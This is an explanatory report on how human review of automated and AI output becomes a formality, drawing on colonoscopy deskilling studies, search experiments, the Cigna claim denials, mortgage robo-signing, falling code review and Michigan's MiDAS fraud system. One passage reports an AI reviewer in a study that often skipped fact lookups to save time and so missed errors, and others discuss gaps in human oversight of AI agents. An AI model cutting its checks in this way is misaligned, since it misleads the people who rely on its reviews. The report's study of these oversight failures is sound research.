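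Beginners often learn on simple work, which is also the easiest to automate. *Ontological deskilling*, an article about doctors, describes the concern that trainees who delegate tasks to machines lose the chance to repeat them, be corrected and improve. *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, a position paper from a European medical society, uses the term "never-skilling" for people who rely on AI before they have mastered the basics. Both describe a risk without measuring how common it is. Beginners can also learn from a machine's corrections, at least if the machine is usually right and they try the task first.

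### The Polish colonoscopies

The best-known evidence that experienced people lose skill when they work with AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, looking for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

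At the end of 2021, four Polish clinics introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen during colonoscopies. As part of a trial, they used it on some days and not on others. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked only at examinations done without the software. They compared the three months before it was introduced with the three months after, leaving out the first 100 colonoscopies at each clinic after the change.

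The detection rate fell from 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations to 22.4 per cent of 648. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had an average of almost 28 years' experience.

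However, a before-and-after comparison can't show that the software caused the fall, because other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics used the free capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations, with and without the software, rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that doctors might have found fewer growths simply because they were tired or hurried. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the doctors spent looking, which would have helped to test this.

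Detection fell at all four clinics, and it fell most at the two with the highest rates beforehand. Regression to the mean could explain the larger falls, since a clinic that has had an unusually good three months will probably do worse in the next three, but it does not easily explain why detection fell at all four.

With the software on, the doctors' detection rate was 25.3 per cent, also below the 28.4 per cent they had achieved before they had any help, although the difference was not statistically significant. In randomised trials, such software has raised detection by about eight points on average. Either the doctors had become less careful even when the software was on, or something else, such as the heavier caseload or a different mix of patients, had lowered detection on all days.

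Osmani also doubted that three months was long enough for doctors to lose a skill they had built up over 27 years, and thought they might have changed their habits instead. A doctor used to waiting for a box to appear on the screen may search less actively on days when no box will come. The result is the same for the patient that day, but the difference matters to the clinic because a habit should be easier to reverse than a lost skill.

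### Later studies in Norway and Japan

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without detection software, then with it, and then without it again. Instead of adenomas, they recorded the share of examinations in which a doctor found a polyp at least 5 mm across:

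| Doctors | Before the software | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Neither group did significantly better or worse after it was removed than at the start. The inexperienced doctors' rate was higher at the end mostly because several doctors with low rates did very few examinations in the last phase. The rise almost disappears once the analysis allows for differences between doctors.

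This is reassuring, but it does not contradict the Polish result. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using the software, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may fade once the software is gone. Their study could have missed a moderate loss, because the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent. The study also did not test never-skilling, because even the inexperienced doctors had done at least 100 colonoscopies before it began.

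In a Japanese study closer to the Polish conditions, Taishi Okumura and colleagues installed detection software in half of a hospital's examination rooms and followed its doctors for three years. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) reports that detection without the software did not decline, and that doctors who started with high detection rates continued to improve. The study covered 53 doctors and 4,712 colonoscopies but did not assign patients at random, as *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) notes. Ordinary learning over the three years could also have hidden some harm from the software.

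*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese study, points out that doctors found large adenomas and invasive cancers significantly more often in the examinations without the software. The letter suggests that the software may draw doctors' attention to trivial growths. Patients were not randomly assigned, so the two groups may also have differed in ways the researchers could not match. Either way, a steady adenoma detection rate does not prove that doctors are finding the growths that matter most. The reverse may have happened in Poland, where the detection rate fell but the average number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

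Sánchez (2026), reviewing AI and doctors' reasoning in *Augmentation or erosion*, concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI does not show how large or lasting the effects are. Together, the three colonoscopy studies make a temporary change of habit more likely than a permanent loss of skill, at least among doctors who trained without the software. A randomised crossover trial, in which doctors work with and without AI in a random order, would test this much better.

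### How lost skill can cost reviewers their jobs

Deskilling can make review easier to cut. In the earlier example of a publisher, reviewers who caught 60 per cent of ordinary errors prevented an average loss of $12 per article, at a cost of $10. If they catch only 45 per cent, they prevent a loss of $9, and even a publisher that bears the whole loss would save money by dismissing them. If it dismisses only some, the rest have more to read and less time to train anyone, so they will probably catch even fewer errors, which would strengthen the case for dismissing them too.

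Braverman's thesis suggests a different outcome, because less skilled reviewers are also cheaper. If the cost of a review falls from $10 to $6, the gain after costs rises from $2 to $3 per article, even though more errors escape. A manager who thinks only about ordinary errors would have good reason to keep the job but deskill it. But review in the example also prevented $30 per article in losses from rare disasters. If reviewers' ability to catch the errors that cause them falls by the same amount, deskilling saves $4 per article but adds $10.50 in losses. In a year without a disaster, the manager would see only that review had become cheaper.

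The evidence for this loop is uneven. Wallace and Kalleberg's study supports the step from cost pressure to simpler work, and the translators' surveys link machine drafts to lower pay and less control. The step from working with a machine to catching fewer errors rests mainly on the Polish study, which the later studies did not confirm. The last step, in which managers cut reviewers because the reviewers catch less, is an inference. The managers in Denver and New York published no figures on what their copy editors caught, so a decline in skill is very unlikely to have persuaded them.

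An organisation can try to break the loop by having reviewers regularly work without the machine, as the transplant society's paper recommends. Gaube and colleagues describe taking over when an AI system fails as a basic aim of human oversight, and a reviewer who never works unaided may not be able to do it. Regular practice would also let managers measure what their reviewers can still find. But it can only maintain skills that reviewers already have. A translator with 25 years' experience may recover after a few weeks of translating from scratch, while a new one who has only corrected machine drafts would first have to learn how.

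## How review becomes a formality

Even a skilled reviewer needs time to use the skill. The time available for each item follows from simple arithmetic:

seconds per item = reviewers × hours × 3,600 ÷ items

Five reviewers who each work six hours a day can spend six minutes on each item if 300 arrive daily, 36 seconds if 3,000 arrive, and 3.6 seconds if 30,000 arrive. If a proper check takes five minutes, the team can do 360 a day. Review can disappear this way without anyone deciding to remove it, when a manager approves a tool that produces more items and doesn't add reviewers.

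*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a theoretical paper on AI and public institutions, expresses the limit on review as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of items, L the time each one needs and C the total time reviewers have. Beyond that limit, some items go unread or all of them get too little attention. An organisation can easily miss this change because it sees only the errors its reviewers catch. Suppose 5 per cent of items contain an error. Among 300 items, reviewers who catch 60 per cent of the 15 errors find nine and miss six. Among 3,000 items there are 150 errors, and if hurried reviewers catch only 6 per cent of them, a manager who counts corrections still sees nine, although 141 errors get through.

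Patent offices provide some evidence that review gets worse when reviewers have less time. According to research that Naito cites, examiners who are promoted get fewer hours for each application. They then search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid. Inexperience can't explain this, since promoted examiners have more experience.

Hiring helps only for a while if the load keeps growing. At 30 per cent growth a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays overload by 2.6 years. Naito therefore favours limiting how much work enters review. Patent offices can't easily do that, because anyone may apply. Japan's received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in November. A newspaper, however, can always publish fewer stories to stay within its reviewers' capacity.

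A tool's accuracy is a poor guide to how much review it will need. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2 per cent of one system's output and 29.6 per cent of the other's. At 3,000 items a day, the first system would need almost 300 more reviews daily than the second.

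### Rare errors are easy to miss

Reviewers may look less closely even when they have enough time. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation leaves people with the tasks that suit them least. They have to watch a system that usually works, then step in when it fails in an unfamiliar way. Reviewing a good machine's output is much the same job, because nearly all of it is fine.

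In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tested whether people miss more targets when targets are rare, using images a little like airport baggage scans. People missed 7 per cent of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did. Wolfe and colleagues thought that people who keep finding nothing learn to give up sooner.

Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, found a different cause. They asked 20 young adults to look for a tool among other objects. Half of them could press a key to reverse their previous answer:

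| Share of images with a target | Missed, no chance to correct | Missed, with corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

In Fleck and Mitroff's experiment, many people had evidently seen the rare target but pressed the "absent" key out of habit. A button that lets reviewers take back their last decision would be a cheap remedy. But the participants took less than three seconds per image on average, while a radiologist typically spends 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray. Fleck and Mitroff doubted that rarity caused radiologists' mistakes, citing a large study that found no such effect.

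Later studies have been less reassuring. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that trained radiologists and airport screeners do miss more targets when targets are rare. Several obvious remedies have failed, including making people wait before they answer and showing them which parts of the image they haven't looked at. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) studied 60 people and attributed most misses to wandering attention. That could explain why a forced wait doesn't help, since people can spend it thinking about something else.

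People are also more likely to miss kinds of target that rarely appear. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a screening game in which players spotted 92 per cent of the illegal items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time.

The publisher in the earlier example makes a $5 million error in one article in 100,000. If reviewers catch 27 per cent of these errors instead of 60, they prevent an average loss of $13.50 per article instead of $30. A $10 review still prevents more loss overall than it costs, but a publisher that bears only a quarter of the loss has much less reason to pay for it.

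Adding reviewers doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that people who labelled images missed more targets as the targets became rarer, even after the researchers combined several people's answers. In the condition where individuals missed more than half the targets, combining their answers did not reduce the misses. Majority voting would explain this. When three people each miss 60 per cent of targets independently, a majority vote misses 65 per cent. If any one of them can raise the alarm, they miss only 22 per cent, but they also raise more false alarms.

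All of these experiments used pictures. A copy editor reading a story for meaning is doing a different task, so the percentages don't apply to copy editing, although the direction of the effect probably does.

### When the machine is usually right

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output when their own judgement or other evidence should have led them to reject it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says the strength of this bias appears to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

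Some of the decline in review may be a reasonable way to save effort. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua models a recruiter who can follow an AI's advice or check a candidate personally. Suppose checking always gives the right answer, but takes effort equivalent to a fifth of the value of a correct decision. A recruiter whose AI is right 75 per cent of the time should check every candidate and will make no mistakes. A recruiter whose AI is right 85 per cent of the time should check none and will be wrong about 15 per cent of them. The better AI leads to worse decisions, even though both recruiters act sensibly.

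Dell'Acqua then hired 181 professional recruiters and gave each of them 44 job applications to assess for mathematical ability. The applications described real people who had taken an international skills test, so he knew the right answers. He randomly assigned each recruiter an AI with perfect predictions, one about 85 per cent accurate, one about 75 per cent accurate, or none. He told them how accurate their AI was, let them practise with it, and paid a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

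Recruiters with the 75 per cent AI spent longer on each application than those with the 85 per cent AI, and followed the AI's advice less often. They also made better decisions on average, but the difference was statistically significant only on a ten-point scale that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it. On a simple count of right and wrong decisions, they still did better, but the difference could have been due to chance. The evidence that better AI reduces effort is therefore stronger than the evidence that it worsens decisions. Recruiters with either AI did better on average than those without one, and those with perfect predictions did best.

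An AI reviewer can also skip checks to save time. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewed drafts by another AI and could look up the facts behind each line. Its instructions counted each lookup as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours. Checking every line took nine lookups, or 27 minutes, so it was worthwhile if more than 4.5 per cent of drafts contained an error. In 96 per cent of reviews, the AI looked up everything or nothing, and it switched between the two at a stated error rate somewhere from 2 to 5 per cent.

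When the AI looked up a line that exposed the wrong figure, it corrected the error in all 20 cases, so its extra misses came from looking up fewer lines rather than from carelessness. But it also neglected the useful middle course of making a single lookup, which caught 32 per cent of errors. At an error rate of 2 per cent, that lookup would take three minutes and save an average of 3.8.

A reviewer who is told that a tool has improved may stop checking its output altogether. That is fine if the stated error rate is right, but a reviewer who has stopped checking won't find out if it is wrong.

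But people don't always become less careful after a good start. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked figures that an AI had entered from tables of emissions data. Varying the AI's accuracy on the first three screens made no difference to how people treated the next seven. Attitudes mattered more, since people who liked AI corrected it less often and were less accurate overall.

The *International AI Safety Report* describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, apparently the one in *Bias in the Loop*, in which people were less likely to correct the AI if doing so took extra effort. But *Bias in the Loop* reports slightly higher overall accuracy when people had to supply a correction, at 68 per cent compared with 66. Perhaps the extra work also discouraged them from changing figures that were already right. An organisation that makes rejection harder than approval should still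 expect fewer rejections.

Review may also fail because people run the wrong checks. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised an AI agent that wrote code, some of which contained defects that caused no obvious failure. They fixed the defect in 10 of 36 such tasks in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second, so they did not get worse with repetition. People who knew the programming language better did better, but those with more experience of AI agents did not. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, the participants were confident while they missed defects, because they ran generic checks instead of tests that would have exposed the fault.

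### Signing without reading

In March 2023 the investigative newsroom ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, a large US health insurer, had rejected more than 300,000 payment claims over two months in 2022. They had spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Spending two minutes on each would have taken 10,000 hours.

Cigna's software compared the diagnosis on each claim with a list of tests and treatments the company would pay for, then sent the mismatches to a doctor in batches. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica, "We literally click and submit." At 1.2 seconds per claim, a doctor could not open the patient's file. Some state laws require a doctor to make these coverage decisions.

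Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. It said the system sped up payment for routine procedures, and that the review took place after treatment, so it did not deny anyone care. But patients whose claims Cigna wrongly rejected could still have to pay the bill. The company also said that the software only matched codes and was not AI. If the list is right and the codes are accurate, a doctor may have little to add, but that would justify letting software reject the claims openly rather than putting a doctor's name on them. ProPublica found a company document showing that Cigna expected only about 5 per cent of people to appeal, so the doctors who signed the rejections would have learned of few mistakes.

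Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of their claims and let others go ahead, without deciding whether the doctors' review had been adequate.

American mortgage companies did something similar before 2010. In many states, a lender that wants to repossess a home must go to court, where it usually submits a sworn statement from an employee who claims personal knowledge of the loan. Jeffrey Stephan, who signed such statements for GMAC Mortgage, testified that he signed about 10,000 documents a month and did not check most of what they said. If he worked 22 eight-hour days a month and did nothing else, he had about 63 seconds for each. After testimony like his became public, several large lenders suspended foreclosures in the autumn of 2010. In February 2012 the five largest mortgage servicers agreed to a $25 billion settlement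 over these and other abuses with the federal government and 49 states.

The lenders' defence resembled Cigna's. They said that the figures in the files were generally right and that most of the borrowers had stopped paying. This may have been true, but the signatures were no evidence for it, because the signers had not looked at the files.

The main difference is how easily an outsider could find out how reviews were done. A homeowner's lawyer could question Stephan under oath about how he worked, but a Cigna patient received only a letter and could not ask the doctor how long the review had taken. Filing a false affidavit also wronged the court, whether or not the borrower owed the money. Mortgage companies therefore had to answer for the missing review, while Cigna could argue about whether its decisions were correct.

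### Code that nobody reads

Programmers usually submit a change to shared software as a "pull request", which a colleague reads before it becomes part of the product, much as a copy desk reads an article before publication. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, measured how this review changed in public projects at 224 organisations, most of them AI developers, comparing the first quarter of 2024 with the nine months to June 2026.

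The amount of code that a typical regular contributor submitted rose by 183 per cent. Among ordinary contributors, the share of changes that somebody else formally reviewed hardly moved, staying at around 80 per cent for changes without signs of AI use and typically about eight points lower for those with them. But by June 2026, comments per line of code had fallen to 36 per cent of their early 2024 level for changes with signs of AI use, and to 46 per cent for other changes.

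If the amount of code almost tripled while comments per line halved, reviewers were writing very roughly 40 per cent more comments in total. On this evidence, comments per line fell because there was far more code to read, as in the capacity calculation, not because reviewers had become lazy. A count of reviewed changes would have missed the problem almost entirely.

Comments are an imperfect measure of reviewers' attention. AI may write longer code that needs fewer remarks per line, and reviewers may leave trivial points to software. Many changes made with AI leave no trace of it, which could explain why the comment rate fell for both groups. Bodkin and colleagues did not count defects, so their findings don't show that more got through.

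Formal review declined for accounts that used automation to submit at least 300 changes in a quarter. People reviewed about half of these changes in early 2024, but less than 30 per cent later. Among projects that were active throughout, the share fell only to about 40 per cent, so part of the drop came from a change in which projects were active.

The leading AI companies do not publish comparable figures for their own code, but Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, as writing, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." Anthropic has predicted that human review will become the bottleneck in AI development if people can't read code as fast as its model Claude writes it. The company reported that in August 2026 Claude led 26 per cent of its research and development work, which it defines as doing most of a task from a general request while a person supervises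 and approves the result. A person can supervise and approve a result without understanding how it works.

Skipping review is riskier for an AI agent's code than for a compiler's output. A compiler follows fixed rules and rarely makes errors, while an agent has to interpret what someone wants and may get that wrong in code that runs perfectly. Tests catch some of these mistakes, provided that whoever wrote the tests understood the task. There is still a respectable argument that people don't need to read the agent's code, since programmers long ago stopped reading the machine code that compilers produce, and software became better for it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) uses the same comparison, and adds that AI could free researchers to spend more time on oversight and that it leaves detailed logs people can inspect.

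Chan and colleagues call the difference between the oversight a company needs and the oversight it achieves the "oversight gap". They point out that a company with enough staff to review its AI's work may still choose to save the time and money. The same is true of newspapers, so measuring capacity alone will overstate how much checking is done.

### Blame without control

If a reviewer takes 1.2 seconds to approve an item that turns out to be wrong, the record shows that a qualified person approved it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". They take the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the organisation and its technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

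An organisation has a reason to keep a review that finds nothing. A nominal reviewer costs much less per item than a careful one, and may reduce the organisation's share of the loss from an error if courts, customers or the press blame the reviewer. But the organisation can still bear the loss. After the foreclosure scandal, the mortgage companies paid the $25 billion, not the people who had signed the documents.

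Accountability can also make review better. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. The two findings are compatible if accountability works by making people want to check. A reviewer with ten minutes per item can respond by reading more carefully, but one with 1.2 seconds can only refuse to sign, which probably risks their job.

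Reviewers should be held responsible for an error only if they had the time and information to find it and the authority to stop it. If they lacked any of these, the manager who set the workload or chose the software had more control over the result.

### How to test whether review is real

Many organisations judge review by its override rate, which doesn't show how many errors reviewers miss. A rate of 1 per cent could mean that 1 per cent of items contain an error and reviewers catch them all, or that 10 per cent contain an error and reviewers catch only a tenth of them, so that 9 per cent of all items go out wrong. A high rate doesn't prove that review works either, because reviewers who want to look busy can change things that were right.

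*EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI that grades teaching videos, shows that the changes reviewers make may reveal little about the AI's mistakes, even when the reviewers are paying attention. Experts who saw the AI's ratings agreed much less with errors that the researchers had planted than with correct ratings, so they had noticed something wrong. But they changed their own ratings only slightly more often after seeing a planted error (21 per cent of cases) than after seeing a correct rating (17 per cent).

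Time per item is the easiest to check, since most software records when a reviewer opens and approves something. At 240 words a minute, reading an 800-word story once takes 200 seconds, so a reviewer who approves it after 36 seconds can't have read it all at that speed. Approvals in batches are another warning sign. Averages can hide both problems, because a reviewer may spend an hour on one story and a second on each of fifty others. Even a long enough time doesn't prove that the reviewer read the story, since the page can stay open while they do something else.

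Planted errors measure attention more directly. If an organisation plants 100 errors and reviewers find only ten, it can estimate that they also miss about 90 per cent of the real ones, provided these are equally hard to find. With 100 planted errors, the estimate is usually accurate to within about ten percentage points. Airport scanners already do this by adding fake weapons to images of passengers' bags. Screeners learn afterwards that the weapon was fake, and those whose monthly results fall below a set standard must retrain.

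Planting known errors can also improve the checking. Becker and colleagues had 102 students look for a letter T that appeared in a tenth of 250 images, and added 50 images with known targets. The added images helped the students find more of the real targets, apparently because targets no longer seemed so rare. But when there were two kinds of target, the benefit depended on how often the planted ones matched the real ones. A newspaper that plants only spelling mistakes would teach its editors to look for spelling mistakes, and would learn little about whether they can catch a libel.

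The method has other drawbacks. The 50 extra images made up a sixth of everything the students looked at, and a busy news desk may not have time for that much extra checking. A newspaper would also need a reliable way to remove planted errors before publication. Planting errors is not always the best use of reviewers' time. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that readers did not detect more when known cases were inserted than when two people read each scan.

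A third test is to ask for reasons. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend that people who approve important AI output explain their decision in their own words. A manager can then check a sample for identical phrases or explanations that would fit any item. AI can now write these explanations, so they are weaker evidence of review than they once were.

Bodkin and colleagues propose an oral examination instead. An independent auditor picks a piece of work and, at short notice, asks the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If nobody can explain an important part, the company must stop releasing anything that depends on that part until somebody can. If a quarter of all work would fail, 17 randomly chosen audits have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one failure, but reaching the same chance takes 90 audits if only 5 per cent would fail. No AI company has tried this yet, and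 good auditors would be expensive. A newspaper could do a simpler version by asking an editor, an hour after they approve a story, which document supports its main accusation.

Mistakes discovered later are useful too. Chan and colleagues suggest checking how much human and automated review each defect received. An organisation that did this regularly could learn whether most of its errors get past careful reviewers or go unread. Those problems need different remedies, but such a study always comes after the harm.

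Finally, someone has to check whether a rejection stops anything. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, distinguishes an effective gate, where a rejection changes what the system can do next, from an advisory review, where the system records the rejection but can go ahead anyway. An organisation can find out which it has by rejecting a harmless test item and seeing whether it goes out. It should also ask what happens to reviewers who reject real items. If they have to fill in a long form, explain themselves to an annoyed manager and still meet the day's quota, they will probably soon learn to approve.

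## What followed when benefit agencies and an aircraft maker cut human checks

Cigna kept a doctor's name on every claim it rejected, but in October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency switched on a computer system that could accuse people of fraud, find them guilty and collect the money without an employee opening the file. Australia's government automated a similar check on benefit recipients from 2015, and in 2019 Boeing planned to remove hundreds of aircraft inspectors. Michigan, Australia and Boeing all later faced courts or investigators who could demand records, so the evidence about them is much fuller than for most newspapers.

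### Michigan's reluctant examiners

Before the new system, an examiner at the agency decided whether a person who had been overpaid had lied or made a mistake. A finding of fraud carried a penalty of up to four times the overpayment.

Examiners often hesitated to call a mistake fraud. A consulting company, CSG Government Solutions, told the agency to reverse a culture in which staff were "reluctant to render a fraud determination" because they found the penalty too harsh, according to *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a 2020 opinion from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in a lawsuit by five claimants. Auditors also thought staff were too hesitant and estimated that this may have cost between $158 million and $278 million in overpayments over three years, according to Bridge Michigan.

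Michigan owed the federal government almost $4 billion for unemployment benefits after the 2008 recession. When the state requested bids for a new system in 2010, it gave priority to cutting operating costs. The contract to build the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, was worth more than $47 million.

A year before MiDAS started, the agency laid off 432 people, about a third of its staff. Associated Press' *Michigan To Cut Staff At Unemployment Offices* (2012) reported that the layoffs would save $35 million a year and leave about 800 employees. Officials blamed a fall in federal funding. They had a reasonable case, since 177 of the 432 were temporary workers from the recession and caseloads had halved since 2009, as Associated Press' *Michigan unemployment workers to be laid off* (2012) noted. But officials also said technology would streamline the work. Undark's *Government's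 Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* reports that the agency laid off hundreds of employees who had investigated fraud.

### How MiDAS decided that someone had lied

MiDAS compared claimants' reports with their employers'. When the two differed, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. Claimants who used the agency's website had 10 days to answer, and those who used paper had 14. If no answer arrived in time, MiDAS recorded that the claimant had knowingly committed fraud. It did the same when a claimant ticked certain multiple-choice answers, such as "I needed the money," even if the claimant also wrote that the mistake was unintentional.

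The system then sent a bill for the overpayment and the penalty. The claimant had 30 days to appeal. After that, MiDAS could intercept the person's tax refunds, and the agency could take part of their wages. The district court noted that the software could not determine whether anyone had meant to mislead the agency.

Failing to answer a questionnaire is poor evidence of fraud when the person may not have seen it. MiDAS searched records going back six years and posted many questionnaires to online accounts that people had stopped checking once their benefits ended. Patti Jo Cahoo stopped receiving benefits in June 2013. The agency posted a questionnaire to her account in May 2014, and a year later MiDAS found her guilty because she had not replied. It billed her $34,475, including a $28,380 penalty. Cahoo admitted deleting the agency's emails, so the agency was not wholly to blame for her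 failure to reply, but deleting them does not show that she had lied about her job.

The agency also drew false conclusions by averaging wages. Employers reported wages for a whole quarter, but a claimant's eligibility depended on each week. Kevin Grifka earned $9,407.13 in early 2015 before losing his job at the start of February. The agency divided this by the quarter's 13 weeks and concluded that he had earned $723.62 each week, including the weeks when he was unemployed and claiming benefits. Any claimant who had worked for only part of a quarter could appear to be working in secret.

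MiDAS also tended to accept the employer's account when it differed from the worker's. Carmelita Colvin's employer reported that she had quit, but Colvin said she had been suspended and never heard back. When a judge heard the case, nearly six years after the charge, the employer acknowledged relying on second-hand accounts from two other workers, which an examiner might have learned by phone in an afternoon.

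Claimants could not easily reach an examiner either. Michigan's auditor general found that about 90 per cent of more than 260,000 calls to the agency in one month of 2014 went unanswered, according to Undark.

CSG had recommended that MiDAS propose a decision and an examiner review it, rather than full automation. An examiner who disagreed would have needed a manager's approval, so the check would have been weak because agreeing with the computer was easier. But a person would still have reviewed each flagged case before a bill went out.

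### How many findings were wrong

The often-quoted error rate of 93 per cent comes from a partial review in 2016. Associated Press (2017) reported that the state had looked again at 22,427 automatic findings, overturned 20,965 and upheld 1,462. Other totals differ because they cover different cases and dates:

| Date of figure | What it counts | Number | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | Fraud cases from late 2013 to mid-2015 | 53,633 | – |
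| January 2017 | Automatic findings reviewed so far | 22,427 | 93% |
| February 2017 | Cases under review, affecting about 40,000 people | About 50,000 | – |
| August 2017 | Findings by computer alone, without an appeal | 40,195 | 85% |
| August 2017 | Findings that also involved an investigator, without an appeal | 22,589 | 44% |
| August 2017 | Cases already resolved through appeals | 4,955 | – |

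The first total comes from Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The February figures come from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). The last three rows come from the agency's final count, *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), the best one to use because it covers the whole period. It lists 67,739 cases involving 49,910 people, but does not explain why the total had grown by about 14,000 since December.

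Applying the two reversal rates gives about 44,100 wrong findings out of the 62,784 that the agency reviewed, or 70 per cent. This fits the usual estimate of 40,000 wrongly accused people, since some had more than one case. Kohl's *Automated Stategraft*, a law professor's case study, applies the 93 per cent rate to more than 60,000 findings. The result, about 56,000 errors, is almost certainly too high. If the first 22,427 findings all belong to the 40,195 that the computer made alone, about 74 per cent of the other computer-only findings were wrong.

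People wrongly found to have committed fraud may still have owed money. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to defraud it. In other cases, it could no longer show that they had earned anything in the weeks in question. The agency had wrongly penalized both groups, including some people who had been entitled to the money.

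The 44 per cent error rate among cases with an investigator is the most useful figure for anyone who plans to put people back into such a process. It is about half the rate for the computer alone, though the two groups may have differed in other ways, and it is still very high. Employees who decided cases had to follow the same decision rules as MiDAS and used the same averaged wages. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) lists the agency's reasons for 6,872 reversals in cases with some staff involvement. Averaging accounted for 72 per cent of them, and another 15 per cent came after staff contacted the claimant and got new information, which an examiner could have tried to do originally.

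Even the records of who had decided a case could be misleading. Kristen Mendyk's file lists an employee's username where the case was opened and "batch", the label for an automatic step, where it was decided and closed. Those steps happened within seconds of each other, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. An agency witness still testified that an examiner had made the decision.

### Who noticed in Michigan

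Appeal judges had strong evidence that something was wrong. According to an audit reported in FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016), judges upheld the agency in only 8 per cent of fraud appeals, compared with 21 per cent of other appeals. By April 2015, more than 26,000 appeals were waiting for a judge. Each judge could correct only one case at a time, while the software kept producing more.

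Lawyers at the University of Michigan and the Sugar Law Center in Detroit compared hundreds of clients' letters and worked out rules that the agency had not published. In 2015 the Sugar Law Center and others sued in federal court. The agency switched off automatic fraud findings that August.

Stephen Geskey, a lawyer and former director who led the agency's policy group, testified that he had recommended against the decision rules for fraud much earlier and that his advice "went unheeded". In its 2021 opinion in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, the U.S. District Court said it was unclear whether he told the director, Sharon Moffett-Massey, or her predecessor. Moffett-Massey testified that she knew of no real problem with MiDAS until staff told her it was finding fraud too often, and that she then had the feature turned off. If so, an internal warning did eventually lead to a change, but by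 then the agency was also facing a lawsuit and bad publicity.

In September 2015 an official at the US Department of Labor told Moffett-Massey that an automated system is not allowed to determine fraud. She replied that her staff had found no such limit in the regulations. When the department formally ruled against the agency that November, Geskey drafted the reply defending automatic decisions, and Moffett-Massey signed it. An employee who has lost an internal argument may later have to defend the policy to outsiders, who cannot know that the organisation's own lawyer had doubts.

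### The penalty fund

Penalties went into a state fund that also received penalties and interest from employers. Critics often point out that the fund grew from about $3 million to more than $150 million, but this comparison starts two years before MiDAS. Gielczyk (2019), in *Contingent Fund, Penalty and Interest Account*, a briefing for Michigan legislators, gives the yearly figures:

| Fiscal year | Income, $ million | Balance at the end, $ million |
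|---|---|---|
| 2010–11 | 16.7 | 3.1 |
| 2012–13 | 26.7 | 35.1 |
| 2013–14 (MiDAS starts) | 29.4 | 63.5 |
| 2014–15 | 47.7 | 110.0 |
| 2015–16 | 61.0 | 159.5 |
| 2016–17 | 31.2 | 159.9 |

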